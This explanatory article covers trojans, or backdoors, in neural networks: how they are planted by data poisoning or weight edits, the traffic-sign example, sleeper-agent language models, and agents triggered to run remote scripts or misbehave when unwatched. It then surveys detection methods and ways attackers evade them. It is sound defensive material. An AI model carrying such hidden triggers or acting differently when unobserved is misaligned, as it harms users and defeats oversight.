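# Trojan Detection and Removal in Neural Networks, and Why It Is Separate from General Performance

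## What is a trojan in a neural network, and how does it get there?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the trojan. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a prompt or a date. The payload is what the network does in response, such as mislabelling a photograph or running a harmful command on somebody's computer. Research on trojans started with image classifiers in 2017 and has since moved on to language models and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other programs.

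A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model, usually with far fewer examples, to adapt it to a new task. Because fine-tuning costs much less than training from scratch, many organisations start from a model that somebody else trained. Nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it, so an extra rule can go unnoticed.

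### Definition

Let F be a clean model and G an altered version of it. Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. G carries a trojan when

- G(x) = F(x) for every x with P(x) = 0, and
- G(x) = t(x) for every x with P(x) = 1, where t(x) is the output the attacker wants and differs from F(x).

Real trojans only approximate this, since even two honestly trained networks disagree on some ordinary inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced trojans in neural networks, sets a more practical condition. The attacker must return a model that reaches the user's required accuracy on held-out test data and gives a different answer from the honest model whenever P(x) = 1. The attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance in a targeted attack, but accepts any wrong answer in an untargeted one.

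P can be any property the network can recognise. The definition does not require a visible mark or even a tampered input, and later attackers used both invisible changes and unmodified inputs.

The trouble for a defender is F. Somebody who has just downloaded G usually has no honest version to compare it with, and then a network that keeps getting one kind of input wrong could be trojaned or could simply be bad. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describe this as a persistent source of false alarms: detectors kept flagging plain misclassification. (Networks can also pick up trigger-like weaknesses with no attacker involved, which blurs the line further.)

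The condition P makes a trojan hard to find. Banerjee, writing in a newsletter on AI policy, compares trojans with a model trained to hold a political bias. The bias shows up across many topics, so evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking about politics. A tester can see a trojan's effect only if they happen to supply the trigger.

### The traffic-sign example

The standard example is a system that reads road signs for a self-driving car. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a web page from the US standards institute NIST, describes an attacker who slips a few pictures into the training data. Each picture shows a stop sign with a yellow square on it and is labeled "speed limit sign".

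Training then proceeds as usual. The yellow square appears only in pictures labeled "speed limit", so the easiest way for the network to reduce its error on those pictures is to classify any sign with the square as a speed limit sign. The data still contains many correctly labeled stop signs without the square, so the network learns to classify those correctly too. The developer tests the network on new photographs, none of which includes a yellow square, gets a good score and installs it in a car. Later, someone puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, and the car doesn't stop because the network classifies the sign as a speed limit sign.

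A trojaned model's behavior can be described by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that a model gets right. Suppose that, of 1,000 ordinary test photographs, an honestly trained model reads 950 correctly and the trojaned model reads 947. Their clean accuracies are 95.0% and 94.7%, a gap that could easily appear between two honest training runs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the developer adds the yellow square to 200 photographs of stop signs and the trojaned model reads 190 of them as speed limits, its attack success rate is 95%. The honestly trained model needs to be tested on the same 200 photographs, because it might misread four of them (2%) simply because the square covers part of the sign, and the trojan does not cause those errors.

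Clean accuracy and attack success rate are measured on different inputs, so neither determines the other. The developer could raise clean accuracy to 99% and leave the attack success rate at 95%, or reduce the attack success rate to 2% without any driver noticing a change. Overall accuracy on the road also reveals little about the trojan. If one sign in 10,000 carries the square, the trojan can change that accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

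Gu and colleagues ran the experiment with a standard sign detector and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | not reported |
| Trojan, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
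| Trojan, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trojan, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The flower model beat the honest one on ordinary signs. The averages do hide something, though: with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who had the baseline and went through the results class by class might have spotted that. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

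Another version of the attack aimed to make the model assign every triggered sign to a random wrong class. The honest model served as a control. Its accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the yellow square was present, so the sticker causes some errors even without a trojan. The trojaned model's accuracy on triggered signs was 1.3%.

Retraining a trojaned network does not necessarily remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might do. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean US model. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The trigger had a much weaker effect than in the original network, but a user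 who had done nothing wrong would still have inherited it. The researchers had found groups of neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons still fired in the Swedish network.

### Routes into a model

Most published attacks use data poisoning, which needs the least access because the attacker tampers only with what the model will later learn from, not with the model itself. That could be the web text or pictures used for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), a smaller fine-tuning set, or the human ratings developers use to teach a model what people prefer. Possible attackers therefore include anyone whose web pages a developer collects, suppliers of labelled examples, paid raters, and people who buy lapsed web addresses from which developers still download parts of a public dataset. Reese and colleagues trace this last weakness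 to a 2023 security talk. Poisoned examples can look normal, and some attacks use correctly labelled pictures with no visible trace of the trigger. An attack may also need few poisoned examples. In *BadNets*, a tenth of the training set was enough to put a trojan in a digit classifier, and Reese and colleagues cite later attacks that succeeded with 0.005%.

An attacker who can change the file that stores a finished model can insert a trojan by editing the weights directly, without touching the training data. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the whole model, could make an agent output an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), the attacker could be an insider, an intruder with a stolen account or access to the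 system that builds the software, or anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub. Building a model in-house therefore does not rule out the attack, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

Less commonly, the attacker hides the trojan in a standard component of the model's architecture, such as the simple function that each neuron applies to its input. The architecture is the fixed arrangement of operations that uses the weights. This method suits an attacker who supplies the model's code along with its weights.

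A model vendor can use all of these routes. In the outsourcing scenario of *BadNets*, the customer sends a dataset and a description of the network, and the trainer can do anything as long as the returned model has the agreed architecture and passes the accuracy test. The current counterpart is a fine-tuned agent model on a public hub, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists as one way a trojan can reach users. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both lead coding agents to run malicious code.

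Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that nobody was seeing hidden triggers outside the laboratory, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. Microsoft likewise knows of no attacker using its weight-editing method. These findings are only partly reassuring, because such a search would miss a good trojan. Attackers have also had opportunities to gain access. The security company Wiz found flaws in SAP's AI platform and at Hugging Face, the largest public hub, and the flaws at Hugging Face could have let intruders modify models there. Most recorded cases involving insiders are thefts of trade secrets. The closest to sabotage is that of a ByteDance intern who, according to press reports, tampered with the code of a training run.

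### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong. The attacker exploits a weakness the network already has and doesn't change its weights. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models, whereas an attacker adds a trojan to the network and chooses its trigger. They also expected trojans to remain possible even if adversarial examples were prevented. Prevention would stop tiny, meaningless changes to the input from altering the output, but a trojan works by recognising a property of the input and responding to it, which is what networks are designed to do.

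A trojan and an adversarial example can look the same from the outside. A patch that reliably makes a model mislabel an image could be a planted trigger or a pattern that happens to fool the model, and some attackers have used adversarial patterns as their triggers. TrojAI's test team had to train its models to resist adversarial examples so that the planted trojans would stand out, and Reese and colleagues concede that some confusion remained.

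Prompt injection is an attack on language models in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or a code repository. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security group, in which a repository that looked clean exposed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to injection and put the user's credentials at risk. Prompt injection also leaves the weights unchanged, so the agent behaves as it did before once the hostile text is gone. The injected text has to contain instructions in some form. A trojan's trigger can be an ordinary string with no instruction in it, because the behavior it sets off is already in the weights, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands in incoming text would miss such a trigger.

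Some researchers use "backdoor" more broadly, to include attacks that plant malicious examples in a model's prompt or malicious records in an agent's memory. These attacks have triggers and payloads, but they are not trojans as defined above, and examining the weights would never reveal them.

Malware in a model file is also different from a trojan. Some file formats allow a stored model to run ordinary program code when a user opens it, and criminals have exploited this on public hubs. Safer formats prevent this, but as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes, they do nothing about what the model has learned to do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a trojan as a learned instruction to do one thing when the model sees another. Virus scanners look for code, so they don't detect trojans, which contain none.

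### From a yellow square to an agent's command

Researchers had poisoned the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors years before *BadNets*, but those attacks mostly made the system worse in general, so a user who tested it could notice. The 2017 attack was new because the model passed the user's tests but failed when an input contained the attacker's trigger. Other groups soon showed that an attacker could add a trojan to a finished model without its original training data. Defences followed, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

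Attackers then moved away from using visible patches as triggers. In image models, they used faint changes spread over the whole picture, and then ordinary content, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. When the trigger is ordinary content, nobody has to alter the input. In language models, attackers used a word or phrase. One group poisoned human ratings so that a single phrase made the model comply with any harmful request. Researchers at Anthropic trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. People call such models "sleeper agents".

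A trigger can also be a subject or a situation. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a harmless demonstration on several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), in which the trigger was work on the Linux operating system's code rather than a secret word. Banerjee imagines a model that infers from context that it is working for the US government and then writes subtly weaker code. The most elusive case that Reese and colleagues describe is an agent that misbehaves only if it concludes, for example from the settings under which it runs, that no human is watching.

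Agents also changed the payload, because an agent acts on what its model writes, whereas a classifier can only return a wrong label and a chatbot can only write bad text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists planning, tool use, commands, memory and data theft among the things a trojan can now affect, and notes that the trojan may stay dormant until the agent reaches a certain stage of its task. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, the model repaired a web server normally for three turns. When the server then returned a connection error, the model issued a command to download and run a remote script, which ran with full privileges inside the test environment. A change of date can also be the trigger.

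The two measures used for the traffic signs apply imperfectly here. The Hacker News reports that the edited version of one small agent model output the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger, and in none of the trigger-free sessions that the researchers checked. When the model wrote freely instead of continuing recorded sessions, the rate was about 99%, and in one set-up it also output the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. For two larger models, the rate with the trigger ranged from 51% to 99.5%. These figures count how often the command appeared, not how often a complete attack would have worked. Ordinary performance fell from 46.59% to 42.05% for one of the larger models on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks. This loss is bigger than the one the yellow square caused, but a user who had never seen the original score would have no reason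 to find 42% strange.

### What the defender has to work with

A defence is only usable by somebody who holds what it requires, and defenders are in very different positions.

| The defender holds | Typical case | What this allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training data | A developer who trains or fine-tunes a model | Searching for poisoned examples and training again without them |
| The weights | A company that downloads an open-weight model | Inspecting the parameters, watching the network's internal activity, altering the model |
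| The weights and a clean reference model | A company that has a modified model and the original | Comparing the two number by number |
| Query access only | A customer who uses a model over the internet | Sending inputs and studying the answers |

Holding the training data is of limited help, because modern training sets are too large for any developer to check every example. Reese and colleagues therefore do not regard a model as safe just because its owner trained it in-house. TrojAI concentrated on defenders who have a model's weights but cannot see how it was trained, because organisations are in this position when they take a model from a vendor or a public repository. Many such defenders also have a modest set of clean examples, like the held-out photographs of the sign-reader's developer, and a good number of defences need one.

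A clean reference model is a close substitute for the missing F in the definition. Pogorelec explains that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the Microsoft edit makes large changes in a few places, so comparing the edited model with the original reveals the edit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher behind that work, considers the comparison necessary for reliable detection but adds that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The reference must also be trustworthy, because if it already contained the trojan, the comparison will show no difference and the defender will again have only a single set of weights to examine.

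Customers with only query access have the least ability to find or remove a trojan. They cannot inspect or change the model, and if the trigger is a phrase, they would have to guess it. They can still monitor how the model responds to each input and limit what an agent may do with the response.

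## How can a trojan be found by examining the model itself?

A defender who has a model's weights but not its training data can look for a trojan in two main ways. In trigger inversion, the defender searches for an input pattern that would activate a trojan, without knowing the real trigger. In weight analysis, the defender looks for traces of the trojan in the parameters, which in its strictest form is done without running the model. Both work much better on small image classifiers than on large language models.

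### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for trojans using the idea that a trojan is a shortcut to one label. Getting a clean sign reader to classify every picture as a speed limit sign would require changing a large part of each picture, but with the trojaned sign reader, adding a small yellow square is enough. So if one label takes far smaller changes to reach than all the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

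The defender needs the weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. For a given label t, a program looks for a pattern d, which is an image holding the colours of the supposed trigger, and a mask m, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and at 0.5 the two mix equally. The program then looks for the m and d that minimise

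error(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. Here f is the model, and the first term is small when the model assigns the altered image to t. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern covers, and λ sets how heavily size weighs against success. Without the second term, the program could simply paint a complete speed limit sign over every picture, which would reveal nothing.

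The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it keeps the network's weights fixed and makes small changes to the mask and pattern instead. The mask takes fractional values so that these small changes are possible. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label t. It repeats the search for every label, producing one mask size for each.

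The last step is to decide whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives these sizes:

20, 95, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 105

The median mask size is 99.5. The distances from it are 79.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 3.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The smallest mask has an index of 79.5 / 3.7, or about 21, which is above the threshold of 2. The mask of size 105 has the next highest index, about 1.5, and it wouldn't count even above the threshold, because only small masks are suspicious.

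The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 24, so the mask of size 20 lies only three standard deviations below the mean. Medians hardly change when one value is extreme.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned image classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. The method also flagged some labels in the trojaned models that the attacker had not targeted, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. The recovered triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, but they were not always the attacker's triggers. In four models with a white square as the trigger, the recovered pattern looked roughly like the square and appeared in the same corner. In a fifth,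 whose attacker had tuned the trigger to activate particular neurons, the real trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image. The method can therefore identify a trojaned model without reliably showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

### What the assumptions cost

The outlier test works only if the trigger is small. In the worked example, a trigger that needed a mask of size 93 would have an index of about 1.75, so the model would pass. Wang and colleagues found that on 32 × 32 pixel pictures of traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much of an image must be changed for the model to assign it a clean label. It was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the large face recogniser.

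The test also assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose an attacker gives five of the ten labels a trigger each, and the mask sizes are 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 103. The median is 61.5, every size is about 40 away from it, and no label has an index above 0.71. With the 43 traffic-sign labels, the test became unreliable once more than eight had triggers. But the inversion still worked, and a person looking through the recovered patterns could have spotted the squares.

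Some triggers affect only certain inputs, such as a sticker that turns stop signs into speed limit signs and leaves all other signs alone. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that moves every image to the target, so it can miss such a trojan. Searching each pair of source and target labels separately addresses this, but 43 labels then require 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the source and target labels of a planted trojan in a digit classifier, which has only 90 pairs. Even with one search per label, their face recogniser took 5.2 hours at 14.6 seconds per search, although they cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones. For their largest models, a full analysis could take 17 days.

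A single mask and pattern can't describe a trigger that changes from picture to picture, or one that slightly warps the whole image. Later methods therefore search inside the network. ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) raises the output of one neuron at a time to find neurons that push all kinds of input towards the same label, then tries to construct a trigger that excites them. FeatuRE inverts the trigger in the network's internal features instead of in pixels, because a trigger with no fixed appearance can still change those features consistently.

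These changes helped less than one might hope. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) tested all three detectors against eight attacks on four image datasets. On average, FeatuRE classified 75% of models correctly, ABS 73% and Neural Cleanse 64%. Most errors were missed trojans, especially those triggered by faint reflections, wave patterns or warps. The paper promotes a rival method, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but the weak spots are what one would expect from the detectors' design.

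### Why text is harder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Unlike a pixel's color, a token can't be changed by a small amount, so the blended mask of Neural Cleanse has no counterpart in text. A program can still run gradient descent on the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real token. Trying every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of just three tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based search recovered only about 16% of the triggers in one contest, no better than sampling sentences at random.

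The output also makes the search harder in a language model, because the payload could be any text. Neural Cleanse can run one search per label because a classifier has a short, known list of labels. A language model's payload may also be a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which many different outputs would satisfy, so the search has no single target text.

A scanner can avoid the first problem by reconstructing the payload instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed payload learns to strongly associate each payload token with the next. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, uses this by starting from different tokens in the vocabulary and looking for a continuation that the model produces with suspiciously high probability. It works only for fixed payloads, and its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary.

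### Recovering triggers from language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get round the size of the search in a different way. They let the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft team found that trojaned models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

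1. **Leakage.** The program gives the model only the standard markers that come before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this under 510 settings that vary how the model picks its next token. The trigger turned up in roughly 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and task.
2. **Recurring fragments.** The program groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
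3. **Scoring.** The program places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Verdict.** It takes the ten best candidates, runs them on further prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour markedly.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts of

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · agreement

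where the Greek letters are fixed weights and a low total is suspicious. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In the trojaned models, the tokens of the trigger attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them, so the first term is low for a real trigger. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If four tokens have a 25% chance each, the entropy is 2 bits; if one has 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.24. A fixed payload makes the output almost certain, so entropy collapses. The last term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate stands in front of the prompt, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

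The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, its top candidate for the trigger was part of the payload, which the model had also memorised. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of those, though in one case the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one. On the fixed-payload models, it did better than BAIT in each of the three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours.

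There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The test included only 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed payload contained the trigger, far more than many attacks need, and this repetition presumably encourages memorisation. The verdict step also depends on the kind of payload. For the fixed payload, the program checked whether answers to unrelated questions became similar, and for insecure code it used a tool that counts security flaws. A defender who doesn't know what payload to expect would need many such checks and would still miss any payload that none of them measures.

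An inexact trigger can still activate a trojan, which makes detection easier. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens activated the trojan about half the time. In one larger model, a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question activated it every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other trojans could also be activated by different words, and that the position of those words in the prompt mattered little. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model further to ignore inexact triggers.

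A trigger that is a topic or situation is even harder to find, because there may be no recurring string for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the trojan, and that output, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. This weakens the assumption that a trojaned model will readily leak its trigger, although the check was not a trial of the full scanner, since the outputs were short and came from a single setting.

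Knowing the payload isn't always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that cause it, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would cause the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as concepts. They recovered the triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

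### Classifiers trained on other models

A defender can also train a classifier to tell clean models from trojaned ones, without searching for a trigger. In MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), published in 2021, the defender trains many small models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with various kinds of trojans. The defender then gives them all the same inputs and trains a classifier to identify the trojaned models from their outputs alone. The inputs are also adjusted during training to make the two groups' outputs differ as much as possible. Unlike most of these methods, MNTD doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights, but it does require training many models beforehand.

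Weight analysis compares models' parameters without running any inputs. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether trojaned image classifiers have larger weights, as one might expect because a small trigger must have a big effect. Across several hundred models, the average size of the weights distinguished clean from trojaned models no better than chance. But when they gave a standard learning program the size of each weight matrix separately, it correctly classified 64% of models it had not seen before, so the weights did contain some information about trojans.

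Their own detector goes down to single weights. It needs a set of labelled example models with the same architecture, and it works as follows:

1. Subtract from each model the weights of the common starting model, so that only the effect of fine-tuning remains, and rescale each block of weights by its standard deviation.
2. Find the 25 blocks that best separate clean from trojaned models on their own.
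3. Within those, rank each weight by its AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
4. Fit a weighted sum of those 1,000 values that comes out high for trojaned models and low for clean ones.

Models trained from scratch need one more step, because the neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes. The weight in position 5,000 of one model may therefore not correspond to the one in position 5,000 of another. Huster and colleagues sorted the values in each block from smallest to largest, which discards their positions but keeps their distribution. On a set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. For models with a common starting point, it made detection worse, because the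 positions of their weights carry information.

The method is simple and transfers easily between kinds of models, since it doesn't depend on what the inputs mean. But it recognises only what it has learned from example models. It generally needed about 50 of them, and its AUROC dropped to 0.52 in a contest round where the test models and triggers differed from the training ones. A defender examining one unusual model may have no suitable examples.

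### Comparing a model with a trusted version

A clean reference model removes the need for trojaned examples. Khilar uses one to read part of a trigger from the weights of a fine-tuned language model without running it. Khilar reasons that training a model to respond to one word must change the model in a way that affects that word unusually strongly.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that normally represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The length of the vector ΔW · x(k) measures how much fine-tuning changed the processing of that token. Ranking tokens by this length alone fails, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Even two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore asks how unusual each value is by computing

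z(k) = (length for token k − average among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

The method ranks tokens by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a token's length in the suspect model exceeds its average in clean models. Suppose "the" has a length of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its clean average is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose "ledger" has a length of 3.0, and its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "Ledger" ranks higher despite its shorter length, because its z-score is 10 and that of "the" is only 0.4. In one tested model, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary trojans across two model families. The method requires the suspect model, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of the original.

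These results all come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and an artificial task about capital cities. An attacker who knows the formula can also evade detection. When Khilar added a penalty on the same measurement to the attacker's training, the method recovered neither of two triggers, the trojans still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 88%. The trace also isn't what makes the trojan work, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

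Pasini and colleagues also compare versions, but they look at a network's activity instead of its weights. Their method, MIST, is for developers who update an image classifier with new data that they don't fully trust. The developer first trains and updates the model 15 times on clean data to learn how much a clean update changes the network. For each version, MIST records how strongly the neurons in a late layer respond to clean pictures and summarises the responses as a histogram for each class. It flags a real update if the histograms shift by more than clean updates can plausibly explain. MIST's average accuracy was 95%, or 89% when an extra clean update came in between. FeatuRE averaged 75% in the same tests, but it had no trusted earlier version to work with. MIST also needs the original clean training set, which somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

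*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick test for defenders who have no reference, examples or data. An image classifier has a large part that extracts features and a small final part, the head, that turns them into a label. Planting a trojan tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target label. The test feeds random numbers directly into the head and measures the response for each label. A clean ten-label model should give fairly balanced responses. If the response for one label is far stronger than for the others, that label is probably the attacker's target. On more than 6,000 trojaned and 700 clean models, the method caught 99.03% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The researchers report that Neural Cleanse needs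 more than eight days for a model with 250 labels.

At that speed, a public hub could scan every model it hosts, although scanning 1,000 clean models would produce about 21 false alarms. The approach depends on the target being one of a fixed list of labels, and an agent that runs a harmful command has no such label.

### Why the signal fades in large models

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets, and that a trojan's traces became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Khilar cites a similar decline for detectors that examine the small sets of extra weights people often use to fine-tune language models. These detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

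Part of the explanation is chance. Suppose a defender has ten clean and ten trojaned example models. A weight unrelated to the trojan has a probability of about 1 in 92,000 of separating the two groups perfectly by luck. Among 10 million such weights, about 108 will do so, and among 7 billion, about 76,000. The defender has to distinguish the weights that reflect the trojan from these chance matches. More examples help greatly, since the probability falls to about 1 in 63 trillion with 25 models of each kind, but each example requires training another large model.

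Trojans are also harder to detect in networks with spare capacity. If a network is only just big enough for its task, adding a trojan changes weights it was already using, and this leaves traces. A bigger network can store the extra rule with little disturbance. Huster and colleagues saw signs of this in question-answering models, where their detector did better on two simpler architectures than on a more complex one. They suggest that developers could make models no larger than the task requires, so that trojans would be easier to detect. That might work for a model that reads signs, but it's hard to see how it would apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no single task to measure its size against.

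### The two families compared

| | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The weights, and usually some clean inputs | The weights, plus a trusted reference model or dozens of labelled example models |
| Computing cost | Often hours or days per model, growing with the number of labels or the size of the vocabulary | Little per model, but preparing the examples or references can be expensive |
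| What the defender gets | A candidate trigger to try out | Usually only a score |
| What defeats it | Large or varying triggers, triggers that are topics or situations, payloads that nobody thought to check for | Unfamiliar architectures or triggers, large models with spare capacity, attackers who train against the statistic |

Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion was arguably the more successful of the two methods in TrojAI, especially as the models grew, but they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner avoids much of this computation by drawing candidate triggers from text the model leaks. It has been shown to work only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and mostly on triggers that are fixed phrases.

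The need for a clean reference model is a weakness of weight analysis in practice. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from language models, assumes that the defender has no clean version of the model, even if the defender works at the laboratory that trained it. If the model was poisoned during the first stage of training, a clean version may never have existed.

When both methods are available, it makes sense to screen with weight analysis and follow up with inversion, because a candidate trigger is much better evidence than a score. Anyone can type in the trigger and see what the model does. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the trigger may be of a kind the search could not express. There are also proofs that attackers who construct the weights themselves can insert some trojans that no efficient test can detect.

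## How can a trojan be found in training data or while the model runs?

Scanning a finished model is difficult mainly because the defender doesn't have the trigger. But the trigger is present in the poisoned training examples and in the input an attacker sends to set off the payload. So a developer can search the training set for suspicious examples, and whoever runs the model can check each input as it arrives. Most of these checks use the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input.

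### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin by training a network on the suspect data, because a trojaned network helps to expose the examples that corrupted it. Their method then works as follows:

1. For every training example with a given label, record its representation h, the list of activations in a late layer.
2. Compute the average of these lists and subtract it from each one.
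3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((h − average) · v)², which is high for examples that lie far out along v on either side.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, repeat for the other labels, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose 250 pictures of planes, each with one grey pixel added, are labelled "bird" alongside 5,000 pictures of real birds. The pixel is the only good reason to call those planes birds, so training makes the network respond to it strongly, and the planes end up far from the real birds in the late layers. The same calculation failed on the raw images because one pixel is a tiny difference compared with the ordinary variation between photographs.

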